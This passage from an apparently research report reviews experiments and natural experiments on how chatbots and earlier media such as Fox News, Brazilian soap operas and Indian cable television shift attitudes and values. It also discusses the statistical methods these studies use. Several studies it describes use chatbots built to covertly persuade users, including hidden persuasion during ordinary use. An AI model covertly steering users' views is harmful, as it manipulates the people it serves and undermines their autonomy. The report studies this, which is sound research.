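The outcome was the importance of personal values, such as achievement and independence, minus the importance of social values, such as tradition and care for others. Relative to the control group, a conversation with ChatGPT raised it by 0.51 SD, one with Claude by 0.46 SD and one with Gemini by 0.37 SD. People gave more weight to their own success, while their unadjusted ratings of concern for others hardly changed. By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared.

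That is good evidence that the effect was mostly temporary, but the experiment was too small to rule out that some of it lasted. Judging by the precision of its other estimates, the margin of error for each chatbot at the third dilemma was about ±0.3 SD. The experiment could not have detected a lasting shift of 0.1 SD, which would matter a great deal across a whole country. The control group also read AI-written text, so the experiment measured only the additional effect of conversation. If the text itself changed people's priorities, the total effect of AI was larger or smaller than the estimates.

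By the third dilemma, differences between people's value profiles had shrunk by about 27% relative to the control group. People became more alike in how sharply they separated important values from unimportant ones, though they did not come to rank their values in the same order. The narrowing was not clearly present straight after the conversations, and part of the gap came from a widening in the control group, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

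Lyu, Kim and colleagues found longer-lasting effects in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026). They built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from consequences. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more, alone.

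In half of the dilemmas, harming someone brings a large benefit, so rules and consequences conflict. In the other half the benefit is small, and both standards reject the harm. The researchers use the two halves to separate a person's attachment to consequences (*C*) from their attachment to rules (*R*):

*C* = share of harms rejected when the benefit is small − share rejected when it is large

*R* = share rejected when the benefit is large / (1 − *C*)

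For example, someone who rejects nine of the ten harms that bring small benefits and five of the ten that bring large ones scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on consequences and 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 on rules. These scores come closer to measuring values than opinions about a policy do, because they draw on many situations.

Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD on rules and 0.98 SD on consequences, with each group leaning towards its chatbot's position. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73 SD. However, everyone in the study talked to a chatbot, so the gaps measure the difference between the two chatbots' effects rather than either one's effect compared with no AI.

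The second study, with 274 Americans and no later follow-up, included a group that had no chatbot. Compared with that group, the chatbot that reasoned from rules raised attachment to rules by 0.77 SD, and the other raised attachment to consequences by 0.67 SD. People then rated 11 proposed policies, such as compulsory organ donation. Lyu and colleagues calculate that a stronger attachment to rules reduced agreement with ten of them. This result is less secure because they randomised the chatbot, not the moral standard, and the chatbot could have affected policy views in other ways.

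A more basic problem is that people were tested on the same dilemmas they had discussed. Someone who had concluded with a chatbot's help that it is wrong to sacrifice one patient for five might just remember that conclusion two weeks later. Rahman and colleagues changed both the dilemma and the portraits, and the effect they found disappeared within minutes. Their chatbots also had no position to promote, so the two papers don't contradict each other. But a convincing test of lasting change in values would need to present new situations at the follow-up.

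### When the chatbot argues towards the middle

A third paper claims effects that grew over time. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people in Hong Kong, with an average age of 23, rated how immoral eight acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings. For the other four, they chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs instead. They rated each act again straight after the chat and two weeks later.

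The chatbot argued for leniency if the first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. It therefore always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to drift that way without any persuasion. A person's rating reflects both a settled opinion and the mood of the day. Somebody who gives an act 8 out of 9 is more likely than not to have been feeling unusually severe, and will probably give a slightly lower rating next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The expected second rating is

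average + *r* × (first rating − average)

where *r* is the correlation between the two ratings. The rating of the acts on which the chatbot argued for leniency fell from an average of 7.5 to 6.8 after two weeks. With an overall average of 5.5 and a correlation of 0.7 (an assumption), regression alone would bring it down to 6.9, almost the whole change. With a correlation of 0.9 it would bring it down only to 7.3, leaving most of the drop to the chatbot.

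The main comparison, with the neutral chats, does not correct for regression to the mean. For acts that people discussed with the persuasive chatbot, Teng and colleagues counted any move towards its goal as positive, so regression raised the score. For acts discussed in the neutral chats, they used the plain change in rating, so falls in high ratings and rises in low ratings cancelled out.

The researchers checked for regression to the mean by splitting the acts from the neutral rounds into those rated above and below 5. Immediately after the chats, those ratings had not changed significantly, while the ratings the chatbot had targeted had moved in the intended direction. This supports a real short-term effect, although people could have remembered ratings they had given five minutes earlier, which would hide regression to the mean.

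The check on the two-week result is much weaker. High ratings in the neutral rounds also fell significantly by the follow-up, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about level. They take this as evidence that persuasion lasted, but it means the gap between the two sets of ratings narrowed. They needed to compare the change from the first rating to the last across the two sets, and they report no such test. The groups were also very small, with roughly two dozen people or fewer in the upward comparison.

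The immediate effect is therefore credible, but the lasting effect is unproven, and the apparent growth over two weeks may well be regression to the mean. Low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.7, more than regression would easily explain, but that result came from only 26 people. The researchers could have avoided this problem by randomising the direction of argument for each act. The outcome is also narrower than the title suggests, because a rating of one manager's nepotism is an attitude to a single act. The chatbot had no consistent lasting effect on how severely people wanted to punish the same acts.

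### Eight weeks of ordinary use

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) studied people using a chatbot as they normally would. He randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

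| Effect on attitudes | SD | Equivalent on a yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

One conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. Kalla drew all three groups from the same pool, so differences between the people who join laboratory and field studies cannot explain the gap. The experiment is large for this field, but not large enough to measure such a small effect precisely. If we assume that the groups were equal in size and that people's earlier and later answers correlated at 0.8, the margin of error is about ±0.05 SD, so the true effect of hidden persuasion could be zero or more than twice the estimate.

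The most likely reason for the gap is that people received different amounts of persuasion. A chatbot in a laboratory study talks about the policy from start to finish, while a hidden persuader has to wait for the user to raise it. Only 3.9% of the public conversations that Zu examined had any political content. A user who wants help with a spreadsheet can also ignore a remark about tariffs or close the window. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* acknowledges that its conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

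Timing adds to the gap because laboratory studies usually measure opinions within minutes. The expert study also recontacted people five to ten months later, when AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the effect of Kalla's open conversation shrank by the same proportion, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.05 SD, close to the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise expects that turning AI's ability to persuade into real influence will be harder. Kalla's result supports them for now. But an effect of 0.034 SD, even if real, is unlikely to be visible in election results or national surveys, so its absence there is only weak evidence that small effects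 are not building up.

Kalla's estimate could also understate AI's effect on values. An economic policy comes up only occasionally in conversations with chatbots, but people ask them for advice about jobs, parents and partners, and almost any answer favours some values over others. However, a person's values should be harder to change than their view of one policy. No experiment has yet compared AI's effects on the two over weeks of ordinary use.

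### What small effects add up to

Whether 0.034 SD matters depends on how much of it lasts. Suppose that a chatbot adds the same 0.034 SD every eight weeks, always in the same direction, and that a share *k* of the accumulated effect carries over from one period to the next. After *n* periods the total is

0.034 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹)

Five years contain about 32 such periods. The last column shows what the total would mean for a yes/no question on which people were evenly split at the start, assuming that the underlying opinions follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

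| Share carried over (illustrative) | Effect after about a year | Effect after five years | People saying yes after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.07 SD | 0.07 SD | 53% |
| 70% | 0.10 SD | 0.11 SD | 54% |
| 90% | 0.16 SD | 0.33 SD | 63% |
| 100% | 0.20 SD | 1.1 SD | 86% |

The same eight-week result could lead to almost no change or to a transformed society, depending on how much of the effect carries over. If half carries over, the effect stops growing within months, because new effects only replace what has faded. If all of it carries over, the effect keeps growing for as long as people use the chatbot. A survey of 1,200 people per wave, which can reliably detect a change of about 7 points, would probably miss the change in the first two cases and detect it in the others.

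Existing follow-ups favour the upper rows of the table. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that about a third remained some weeks after the voter experiment. If the effect decays at a steady rate, the one-month figures imply that only 15–20% remains after eight weeks. In the expert study, 14% remained after a median of ten months, which implies about 70% at eight weeks. The rates differ because opinions seem to revert quickly at first and more slowly later, so no single value of *k* is exactly right.

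These figures all come from one-off arguments about politics, mostly with adults. In the two models of adult change described earlier, settled dispositions imply a low *k* and continual updating implies a *k* close to 100%. Teenagers whose values are still forming may therefore retain far more than the adults in these experiments, and a habit that a chatbot reinforces every week may fade less than an argument heard once. The calculation also assumes that every push is equally effective, but people who have already moved a long way may move less with each further push.

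Kalla's chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so it would pull people towards the middle, like the campaign described in the first section. If supporters and opponents were equally numerous and equally persuadable, only the spread of opinions would change, and the table's last column would not apply. If opinions follow a bell curve, a push of 0.034 SD towards the middle reduces the SD by about 3%, an accumulated push of 0.07 SD by about 5%, and one of 0.33 SD by about a quarter. Only the last would show up clearly in a survey with an effective sample of 800 per wave, which needs a change of about 10%.

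If 70% of people supported the policy at first, the average would fall slightly, by 0.4 × 0.034 = 0.014 SD, because the chatbot would be arguing against more supporters than opponents. A chatbot has to push everyone the same way to move a population's average by the full amount. The three chatbots that Rahman and colleagues tested did roughly that without being told to.

### Taking the chatbot away

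Kalla's design compares one chatbot with another, so it cannot measure AI's overall effect on people who already use it. Researchers can measure that by paying randomly chosen users to stop. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to do so for one day. All had agreed to abstain for $40 a week, and software blocked more than thirty AI assistants.

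Asking the control group to give up AI for one day was a useful precaution because it made the two groups' experience more alike. If the control group had done nothing, the abstainers might have guessed what the researchers hoped to find, or dropped out in greater numbers.

Two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with the control group. The abstainers also met more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from a chatbot. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the reduction in loneliness was 0.16 SD, but only 442 of the 625 answered that survey, and the former abstainers reported using AI less than the control group. The later result may partly reflect this lower use of AI, or differences in who replied.

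Zhao and colleagues did not measure values, so their results are not evidence of a value shift. Their method could measure one if every participant answered Schwartz's questionnaire before the experiment, at the end and several months later. The abstention would also have to last much longer than two weeks, because values that took years to change will not change back that quickly. Even then, the experiment would measure the effect of stopping AI use, which need not be the reverse of the effect of starting. To study the effect of starting, researchers would need to recruit people who don't yet use AI and give a random half of them access.

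Such an experiment would also have to be larger. The table shows how many people it would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect, again assuming a correlation of 0.8 between earlier and later answers.

| Effect on a value (illustrative) | People needed, in two equal groups |
|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,130 |
| 0.05 SD | 4,500 |
| 0.034 SD | 9,800 |

At $40 a week, paying half of the 4,500 people to abstain for eight weeks would cost about $720,000. A government or a large foundation could afford that, but dropouts and cheating would raise the number of participants needed. If a third of the abstainers used AI anyway on a device that the software didn't cover, the measured effect would shrink by about a third. Researchers who record actual use can correct for this by dividing the difference in values between the groups by the difference in the share who abstained.

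Paying people not to use AI would not remove it from their surroundings. They would still read AI-written articles and talk to friends who had asked a chatbot for advice, so the experiment would measure only the added effect of their own use.

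## Learning from natural experiments on television, radio and the internet

Older media often reached some towns or regions years before others. If the reason was unrelated to what people there believed, such as a hill that blocked the signal or a cable contract, the uneven arrival is a natural experiment. An accident or a rule decides who is exposed, rather than the researcher or the people studied. Researchers can then compare whole communities, so their estimate includes what viewers pass on to neighbours who never watched. But exposure was not randomly assigned, so they have to show that the communities were otherwise comparable.

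Most of this research measures attitudes or behaviour. None of the studies below used a values questionnaire such as Schwartz's, so they are mainly useful for their methods and for a sense of how large a new medium's effects tend to be.

### Fox News, worked by hand

Fox News, a conservative American cable channel, began broadcasting in October 1996. By November 2000, 20% of the cable towns in a 28-state sample could receive it. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) asked whether the channel had won votes for the Republicans. Whether a town got the channel depended heavily on its local cable company. AT&T Broadband, which had taken over one of the first companies to sign with Fox, carried it in 32.5% of its towns, while Adelphia, which signed late, carried it in 7.5%.

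The table gives the average Republican share of the two-party presidential vote across 9,256 towns.

| | 1996 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns that got Fox News | 47.9% | 53.8% | +5.9 |
| Towns that did not | 46.7% | 53.8% | +7.1 |
| Difference | +1.2 | 0 | −1.2 |

Comparing the two groups of towns in 2000 alone shows no difference, and comparing only the Fox towns over time shows a Republican gain of 5.9 points. Difference-in-differences uses the 7.1-point gain in the other towns to estimate what would have happened in the Fox towns without Fox, and subtracts it, which gives 5.9 − 7.1 = −1.2. Read literally, this means that a conservative channel lowered the Republican vote share by 1.2 points.

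That reading is wrong because the table gives every town equal weight, whatever its population, and because towns with Fox News differed from those without it. They were larger and more urban, and had 44.5 cable channels on average, compared with 24.7 in the other towns. The estimate changes as the researchers account for both problems.

| Adjustment | Effect of Fox News (points) | Standard error |
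|---|---|---|
| Towns weighted by number of voters | −0.25 | 0.37 |
| Also adjusted for education, income and similar traits | +0.27 | 0.24 |
| Also adjusted for the size of the cable system | +0.80 | 0.26 |
| All of these, within the same congressional district | +0.42 | 0.15 |
| All of these, within the same county | +0.69 | 0.14 |

DellaVigna and Kaplan rely on the last two rows. Among towns in the same district with similar cable systems, neither past votes nor population characteristics predicted which ones had the channel, so its arrival looks close to accidental. Their choice of method still mattered. An earlier draft, which gave every town equal weight, kept 546 towns with doubtful data and covered four fewer states, found no effect.

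Republicans' gain of 0.4 to 0.7 points in the towns that had Fox News amounts to 0.15 to 0.2 points nationally, or about 200,000 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan also estimate the persuasion rate, the share of non-Republican viewers whom the channel convinced to vote Republican. The estimate is 3–8% under a broad definition of viewer and 11–28% under a narrow one, because the narrow one divides the same votes among fewer people. In one part of their data, 16.6% of people said they had watched Fox News in the past week, but only 3.5% had recorded a full half-hour of it in a diary. Estimates of AI's effect per user will also depend on who counts as a user.

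Votes can change without anyone's values changing. Fox News also raised turnout, especially in Democratic districts, so part of the Republican gain came from conservatives who would otherwise have stayed at home. But Republicans gained a similar 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which the channel did not cover. DellaVigna and Kaplan interpret this as a general shift in political outlook.

### Parallel trends

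Difference-in-differences doesn't require the two groups to start out alike. It requires that they would have changed by the same amount without the new medium, an assumption called parallel trends. If the assumption fails, the error goes straight into the result:

estimate = true effect + (change the exposed towns would have had anyway − change in the comparison towns)

Nobody can observe the term in brackets, because it contains the counterfactual. Researchers instead look at periods before the medium arrived, when any difference in trend must have another cause. Relative to other towns, those that would later get Fox News moved 0.26 points towards the Republicans between 1988 and 1992, and 0.24 points away from them between 1992 and 1996. Neither change is statistically significant.

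How strongly such a result supports parallel trends depends on the precision of the test, though people often treat it as proof. These two estimates have margins of error of about ±0.6 and ±0.5 points, so they could not have ruled out an earlier divergence as large as the 0.42 points that DellaVigna and Kaplan attribute to the channel. A third, much more precise check uses towns that got Fox News only between 2000 and 2003. If the channel had been seeking out towns that were already turning conservative, these towns should have been moving towards the Republicans before it arrived. Between 1996 and 2000, the shift in their vote differed from that in the remaining towns by 0.01 points, with a margin of error of about ±0.24.

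Arguments over parallel trends can be hard to settle. Kearney and Levine (2016) compared areas where many people watched MTV with areas where few did, and found that *16 and Pregnant*, an MTV reality show, reduced teenage births. Critics objected that births might already have been falling faster in the areas where many watched before the show began. Kearney and Levine defended their finding, and they also cited tweets in which viewers said the show made them want to use birth control. The tweets make an effect on some viewers plausible, but they are not evidence about the earlier trend in births.

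### Soap operas and arrival in stages

Researchers studying Fox News could compare one period before its arrival with one after. Most technologies spread over many years, so researchers can make many such comparisons. Globo, the network that made most of Brazil's soap operas, entered different local markets at different times, and the families in its programmes were much smaller than real Brazilian families. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) used census data for 1970 to 1991 to compare women in areas that already had the signal with women in areas that did not yet have it.

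Women in areas that received Globo's signal were about half a percentage point less likely to give birth in a given year, a reduction of roughly 5% of the average. Brazilian fertility fell by about half over those two decades, so Globo explains only a small part of the decline. The effect was strongest among poorer women and women in the middle and later childbearing years, which suggests that they stopped having children sooner rather than starting later. La Ferrara and colleagues also used the names parents gave their children, and the content of the soap operas, to argue that these programmes mattered and not just television in general.

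Having fewer children is a change in behaviour that could reflect a new idea of what a good family looks like or a new belief about what other people do. In a field experiment in Rwanda, the psychologist Elizabeth Paluck (2009) had some communities listen to a radio soap opera about reconciliation and others to one about health. The reconciliation programme changed what listeners thought was normal in their society and some of what they did, but had little effect on their personal beliefs.

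Television's arrival in stages can also mislead researchers, a problem economists described clearly only after the Brazilian study appeared. Suppose television slowly makes people more likely to say that a woman should decide about her own health care, by 2 points in the first year after it arrives and 6 points by the second. Without television, their answers would not change.

| Illustrative numbers | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
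|---|---|---|---|
| Region A (television from year 2) | 50% | 52% | 56% |
| Region B (television from year 3) | 50% | 50% | 52% |

Between years 1 and 2, support rises by 2 points in A and does not change in B, which has no television yet. The difference of +2 is the correct estimate. Between years 2 and 3, B gets television and its support rises by 2 points, while support in A rises by another 4. Using A as the comparison gives an estimate of 2 − 4 = −2, as if television had made people more conservative. The standard regression, which gives each region and each year its own level and assumes a constant effect, averages the two estimates to get zero, even though television raised support everywhere it arrived.

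The error comes from using a region that already has television to represent a world without it. Andrew Goodman-Bacon (2021) showed that the standard estimate is a weighted average of all the pairwise comparisons between regions, including the faulty ones. Researchers can avoid the error by comparing newly exposed places only with places that are still unexposed. If a Region C had never received television and had stayed at 50%, comparing A and B with it would give the correct estimates of +2 and +6 for A and +2 for B. Without such a region, television's effects in year 3 can't be estimated because every region has it by then. The same limit applies to any technology that everyone has.

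If AI changes values through upbringing and habit, we would expect its effects to grow slowly. A researcher using the older method could therefore find no effect, or one in the wrong direction, purely because of how the method calculates the effect.

### Cable television in Indian villages

*The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) is the best-known study of television and attitudes to women. It used a survey of people in 180 Indian villages, conducted every year from 2001 to 2003. Cable television was available throughout the survey in 91 villages and never in 68, and it arrived in the other 21 while the survey was under way. In those 21 villages, women became less accepting of wife-beating, less likely to want their next child to be a boy, and more independent in household decisions.

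The measure of attitudes to violence is the number of situations, out of six, in which a woman thinks a husband may beat his wife, such as when she neglects the children or cooks badly. Cable reduced this number by 0.16. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reanalysed the data and reproduced most of the published results, but found that one of the six questions was not the one the original paper had described. The question was supposed to be about a wife whose family fails to provide the expected jewellery or money, but after a suspected dowry murder in Tamil Nadu, the survey team had asked instead about a wife who misuses household money. About 80% of women in Tamil Nadu thought a beating was acceptable in that case, compared with 3.1% in a national survey that kept the dowry wording.

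Of the six questions, that one showed the strongest statistical evidence of a change. Without it, the effect falls from 0.16 to 0.11 and is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. Jensen and Oster replied that they had counted 18 reasonable ways to build the index, and that the effect lost significance in only one. Berk Özler, a World Bank economist, quotes this reply in Development Impact's *How scientific are scientific replications?* and largely agrees with it. He accuses the replicators of data mining for dropping the component with the strongest effect.

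Jensen and Oster have the better case on this point. The index is a simple count, so removing a question that contributed 0.05 was bound to lower it by 0.05. The result slipped from just above the significance threshold to just below it, but it hardly changed, since the margins of error (±0.14 for the full index, ±0.12 for the shorter one) overlap almost entirely.

The replicators also looked at the share of women who rejected beating in all six situations, which tells us more about values. They found no effect of cable on this share (−0.2 points, with a margin of about ±4). If that is right, women dropped one or two of their reasons for excusing a beating, but no more of them came to believe that a husband may never beat his wife. In this report's terms, cable changed some attitudes but may not have changed the underlying standard.

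Iversen and Palmer-Jones also report that cable had almost no effect on women without schooling, who made up 54% of those surveyed. The count fell by 0.06 among them and by 0.32 among women with schooling. If schooling made no difference, a single test would show a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But Özler counted 54 subgroup tests in one table of the replication's first version, and some of those would look significant by chance, so the result needs confirming elsewhere. It is at least plausible, since women without schooling watched less television.

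The study has two further weaknesses that are harder to dismiss. Only 21 villages changed status, so it could detect only large effects, and statistically significant results from studies this small tend to be exaggerated. The changes also appeared in the same year as cable, which is surprisingly fast for attitudes of this kind. Television may work quickly, or something else, such as a new road, may have reached those villages at the same time. Girls' school enrolment also seemed to rise in a second dataset, from Tamil Nadu, but most of that effect disappeared once Iversen and Palmer-Jones accounted for school quality.

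The 91 villages that had cable all along helped to set the baseline, so if cable was still changing attitudes there, the study understated its effect. Women in homes without a television also became more independent, which suggests that the effect spilled over from homes that had one. Comparing owners with non-owners in the same village would have missed that part of the effect.

### Accidents of reception

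In communist East Germany, most people could watch West German television, but the signal did not reach the area around Dresden or part of the north-east. Comparing viewers with non-viewers directly would be misleading, since people who disliked the regime may have been keener to watch. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, therefore used reception as an instrumental variable for watching, with formerly secret survey data.

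An instrumental variable is something that changes people's exposure but affects the outcome in no other way. Researchers compare everyone in one kind of area with everyone in the other, whether or not they watched, and then allow for the fact that reception did not determine viewing completely. Suppose 90% of people watched where there was a signal and 10% where there was none, for example while visiting relatives, and that 60% and 52% respectively said they supported the regime (illustrative numbers). Then

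effect of watching = (60 − 52) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 10 points

The 8-point difference between the areas understates the effect of watching because reception changed the viewing of only 80% of people. Dividing 8 by 0.8 gives an effect of 10 points. The same calculation corrects for cheating in an experiment in which people agree to give up AI. The result applies only to people whose viewing depended on the signal, not to those who would have watched, or refused to, in either area.

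The instrument must change exposure substantially, be unrelated to other causes of the outcome, and affect the outcome only through that exposure. Researchers can check the first condition but have to argue for the other two. If people around Dresden, which had no signal, were poorer or had different political traditions, researchers could mistake the effects of those differences for effects of television. Surveying thousands of people doesn't rule this out, because only a couple of areas had no signal and the people in each shared the same local conditions.

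Contrary to what most people had assumed, East Germans who could watch West German television were more satisfied with life and more supportive of the regime. Kern and Hainmueller explain that people mainly watched it for entertainment, which made life under the regime easier to bear. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern later looked for signs that the broadcasts had helped to mobilise the 1989 protests and found none (*How did West German TV affect East German protests*).

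*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena et al., 2015) used differences in signal strength across German districts to estimate radio's effect on support for the Nazis. Radio slowed the growth of the Nazi vote while the Weimar government controlled broadcasting and kept it hostile to the party. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the stations, radio helped the Nazis within weeks, although the listeners and sets were the same and only the content had changed. A company can change a chatbot's behaviour just as fast with an update, so a study of AI has to record which version people used as well as how much they used it.

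### Effects that outlast the difference in access

Italy's case shows how long an effect can last. Silvio Berlusconi's private television network, Mediaset, spread across the country in the early 1980s and showed almost nothing but entertainment. Some municipalities could receive it several years before others, depending on where the transmitters were and the hills in between. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, compared places with the signal by 1985 with otherwise similar places that got it later.

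When Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994, almost everyone in Italy could watch his television channels, but his party did about a percentage point better in places that had received them early. The advantage lasted for five elections and came mainly from the young and the old, who watched most. The early programmes contained no campaigning for him, but people who grew up with them were less civic-minded as adults and did worse on tests of literacy and numeracy. Durante and colleagues argue that this made them more receptive to his populist message.

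The outcome in the main analysis is voting, but civic-mindedness is closer to a value than anything else measured in these studies. Because the effect came from exposure in childhood, a survey of adults in 1986 would have found little sign of it. This fits the view that people's dispositions settle early.

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2021), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, combined Gallup surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017 with maps of the spread of 3G, the first mobile networks fast enough for ordinary web use. They compared how attitudes changed in regions where coverage grew quickly and where it grew slowly. Going from no coverage to full coverage reduced the share of people with confidence in their government by around 6 percentage points. The effect appeared only where governments did not censor the internet. As 3G spread in Europe, governing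 parties lost votes and populist opposition parties gained them.

Richer or faster-growing regions may have got 3G first and also had changing politics, so Guriev and colleagues used the frequency of lightning as an instrument. Lightning damages network equipment and makes it more expensive to run, so coverage spread more slowly in regions with frequent storms. The instrument is valid only if storms don't affect trends in political attitudes in any other way. This is plausible but not certain, because storms are more common in the tropics and could affect farming or electricity supply.

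An effect of 6 points is large by the standards of this research. But confidence in a government is an attitude toward one particular thing, and it can fall for good reasons. Guriev and colleagues find that people with 3G became more aware of real corruption. Some of the change may have come from this better information, without any change in people's standards for judging a government.

### Experiments on social media

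Researchers studying social media can randomise people instead of waiting for a natural experiment. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott and colleagues (2020) paid randomly chosen Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. These users knew less about the news and were slightly happier. Their views on political issues were also less polarised, by about 0.16 SD, but their feelings towards the opposing party hardly changed. The experiment described earlier, in which people gave up AI assistants, later used a similar design.

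For the 2020 election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, on much larger experiments. In one, some 35,000 users agreed to leave one of the two platforms, most for a week and the rest for six. Leaving for six weeks rather than one had almost no effect on polarisation or trust in the election. In another, the researchers showed users posts in chronological order instead of ranked by an algorithm. Over three months, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political posts, including more from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change measurably.

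Bagchi and colleagues (2024) objected to this second experiment. While it was running, Meta made emergency changes to its ranking algorithm around the election to limit misinformation. By the researchers' estimate, the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by about a quarter, so the control group saw less of it than usual. The experiment validly compares a chronological feed with this altered feed, but most readers wanted to know how a chronological feed compares with Facebook's normal one.

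Randomisation does not protect against this, because the company changed what the control group received. Outside researchers who study a chatbot face the same risk every time its maker updates the model. They can reduce it by asking the company for a frozen version, or at least a dated log of changes, and by asking the chatbot the same test questions throughout the study.

Like the chatbot experiments, these miss spillovers. Facebook's rollout provides a different kind of evidence, because the site opened to American colleges one after another from 2004. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) compared colleges that had access with colleges still waiting, and found that access worsened students' mental health. Their design captures the effect of a whole student body joining at once, which experiments on scattered individuals cannot show.

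### What carries over to AI

Outside laboratories, new media have usually moved averages by a few points at most. Researchers could detect an effect as small as that of Fox News on votes because officials count votes in thousands of towns. There is no such count of how many people hold a value such as obedience, so researchers have to rely on surveys. Under the sampling assumptions used earlier, a survey would need about 235,000 people in each wave to reliably detect a change of half a point, while a typical national sample has 1,200. No existing value survey could therefore detect an effect of AI on values as large as that of Fox News on votes, even though an effect of that size on votes could decide an election.

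East Germans watched West German television to relax, but observers had expected it to spread Western ideas because they noticed those ideas in the programmes. Someone who predicts AI's effect from the political leanings in a chatbot's answers could make the same mistake. If people mostly use chatbots for homework and company, the effects on effort, patience or loyalty to friends may be larger than any effect on political views. Investigators should look at what people do with the system before writing down which values they expect to change, and should test for change in both directions.

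Comparisons between communities that got a technology early and late also miss any effect the two groups share. If Fox News had pushed rival channels or national politicians to the right, the shift would have affected every town, and DellaVigna and Kaplan's method would have subtracted it as part of the general trend. The same applies to AI-written text that reaches people everywhere, so an estimate based on AI's uneven arrival can be much smaller than its whole effect.

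Differences in when people gained access are also harder to find for chatbots than for television. Television spread as transmitters were built and cables were laid, but in most countries anyone with a phone and an internet connection could use ChatGPT within days of its release. The next section covers the exceptions, such as bans, unsupported languages and school rules. Researchers need to record these exceptions while they last. Durante and colleagues could trace an effect on the elections of the 1990s and 2000s only because they knew which transmitters had been working in 1985.

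## Measuring exposure and finding comparison populations for AI

Researchers who studied television could look up when a transmitter began working and which towns it reached. No such record exists for AI. One person asks a chatbot for advice every evening, another reads the AI summary above their search results, and a third gets an email that a colleague wrote with ChatGPT. All of these are exposure, and researchers have to measure them before they can compare more and less exposed people.

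### Asking people

The simplest way to measure exposure is to ask people in a survey whether they use AI and how often. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults and found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In May, *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reported that 65% of American adults had used a large language model in the past week.

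Use was growing, but probably not by 15 points in three months. The share of adults who said they used ChatGPT was nearly the same in both surveys (44% and 43%), but the share who said they used Google's Gemini was about a quarter in the first and 38% in the second. Google builds Gemini into several of its products, so people may disagree about what counts as using it. Trends are also uncertain because Pew changed its question in 2026. Before then, it asked only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one.

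Misreported AI use distorts comparisons between users and non-users. Suppose that using AI moves a value by 4 points, half the population uses it, and 10% of users and 10% of non-users misreport their use. Of the people who say they use AI, 90% do, and of those who say they don't, 10% do. The measured gap is therefore (0.9 − 0.1) × 4 = 3.2 points rather than 4.

Random mistakes like these make an effect look smaller, but mistakes related to people's values can bias the estimate in either direction. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, 51% of users said they at least sometimes felt lazy when using chatbots, and 39% said they sometimes felt they were cheating. People who value hard work may be more reluctant to admit using chatbots. If so, the people who say they don't use AI will seem to value hard work more than real non-users do.

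### Reading what people type

Chat records avoid some of these problems because they show what people did, and AI companies have the best records. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used automated classifiers to analyze more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, followed about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months, and surveyed over 4,000 users. If such a survey included Schwartz's questionnaire, a company could compare changes in people's values with what they had discussed. However, its records would cover only its own product, and outside researchers depend on the company for access.

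Outside researchers can use public collections of conversations, but each comes from an unusual group of users. Zu combined three. The largest, WildChat, comes from websites that gave people access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish their conversations. The second comes from a site where people compare models, and the third contains conversations that users chose to share by link. Only WildChat records both the time and the rough location of each conversation.

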